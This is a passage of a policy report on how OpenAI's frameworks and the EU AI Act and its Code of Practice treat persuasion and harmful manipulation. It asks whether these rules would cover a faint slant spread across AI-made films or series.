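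OpenAI once treated persuasion as one of its main risk categories. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion that April and now tracks three other areas, including biological and chemical capabilities. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI will handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a subject for research under the framework. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a wider problem for society and regulators.

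A year later, in May 2026, OpenAI addressed manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published to comply with Californian and European law. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and its definition includes "coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion", which could cover a campaign of films. But OpenAI has not set severity levels for this risk, although it has for cyberattacks, and it prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. Monitoring suits a chatbot because the conversations pass through OpenAI's systems, but it would reveal much less about a film that people watch on somebody else's platform. The framework also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released to outside users.

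OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It did so because its Astra model had come close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks, so the rewrite alone doesn't indicate that persuasion will return to the list.

The European rules come closest to covering entertainment. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign it must assess four risks in every case, including harmful manipulation. The code defines this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It focuses "particularly" on exchanges of several turns and on influence that people can't reasonably detect.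 The word "particularly" leaves room for one-way content, and a faint slant across thousands of series is hard to detect. But "strategic" implies a purpose, so the definition may not cover a slant that nobody intended.

The European Commission began enforcing the Act's requirements for advanced models on 2 August 2026, including the duty to address harmful manipulation. The Act separately bans some manipulative techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues note. A regulator would struggle to show significant harm to a viewer whose opinion moved by a tenth of a standard deviation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, which is the kind a slanted catalogue would be most likely to do.
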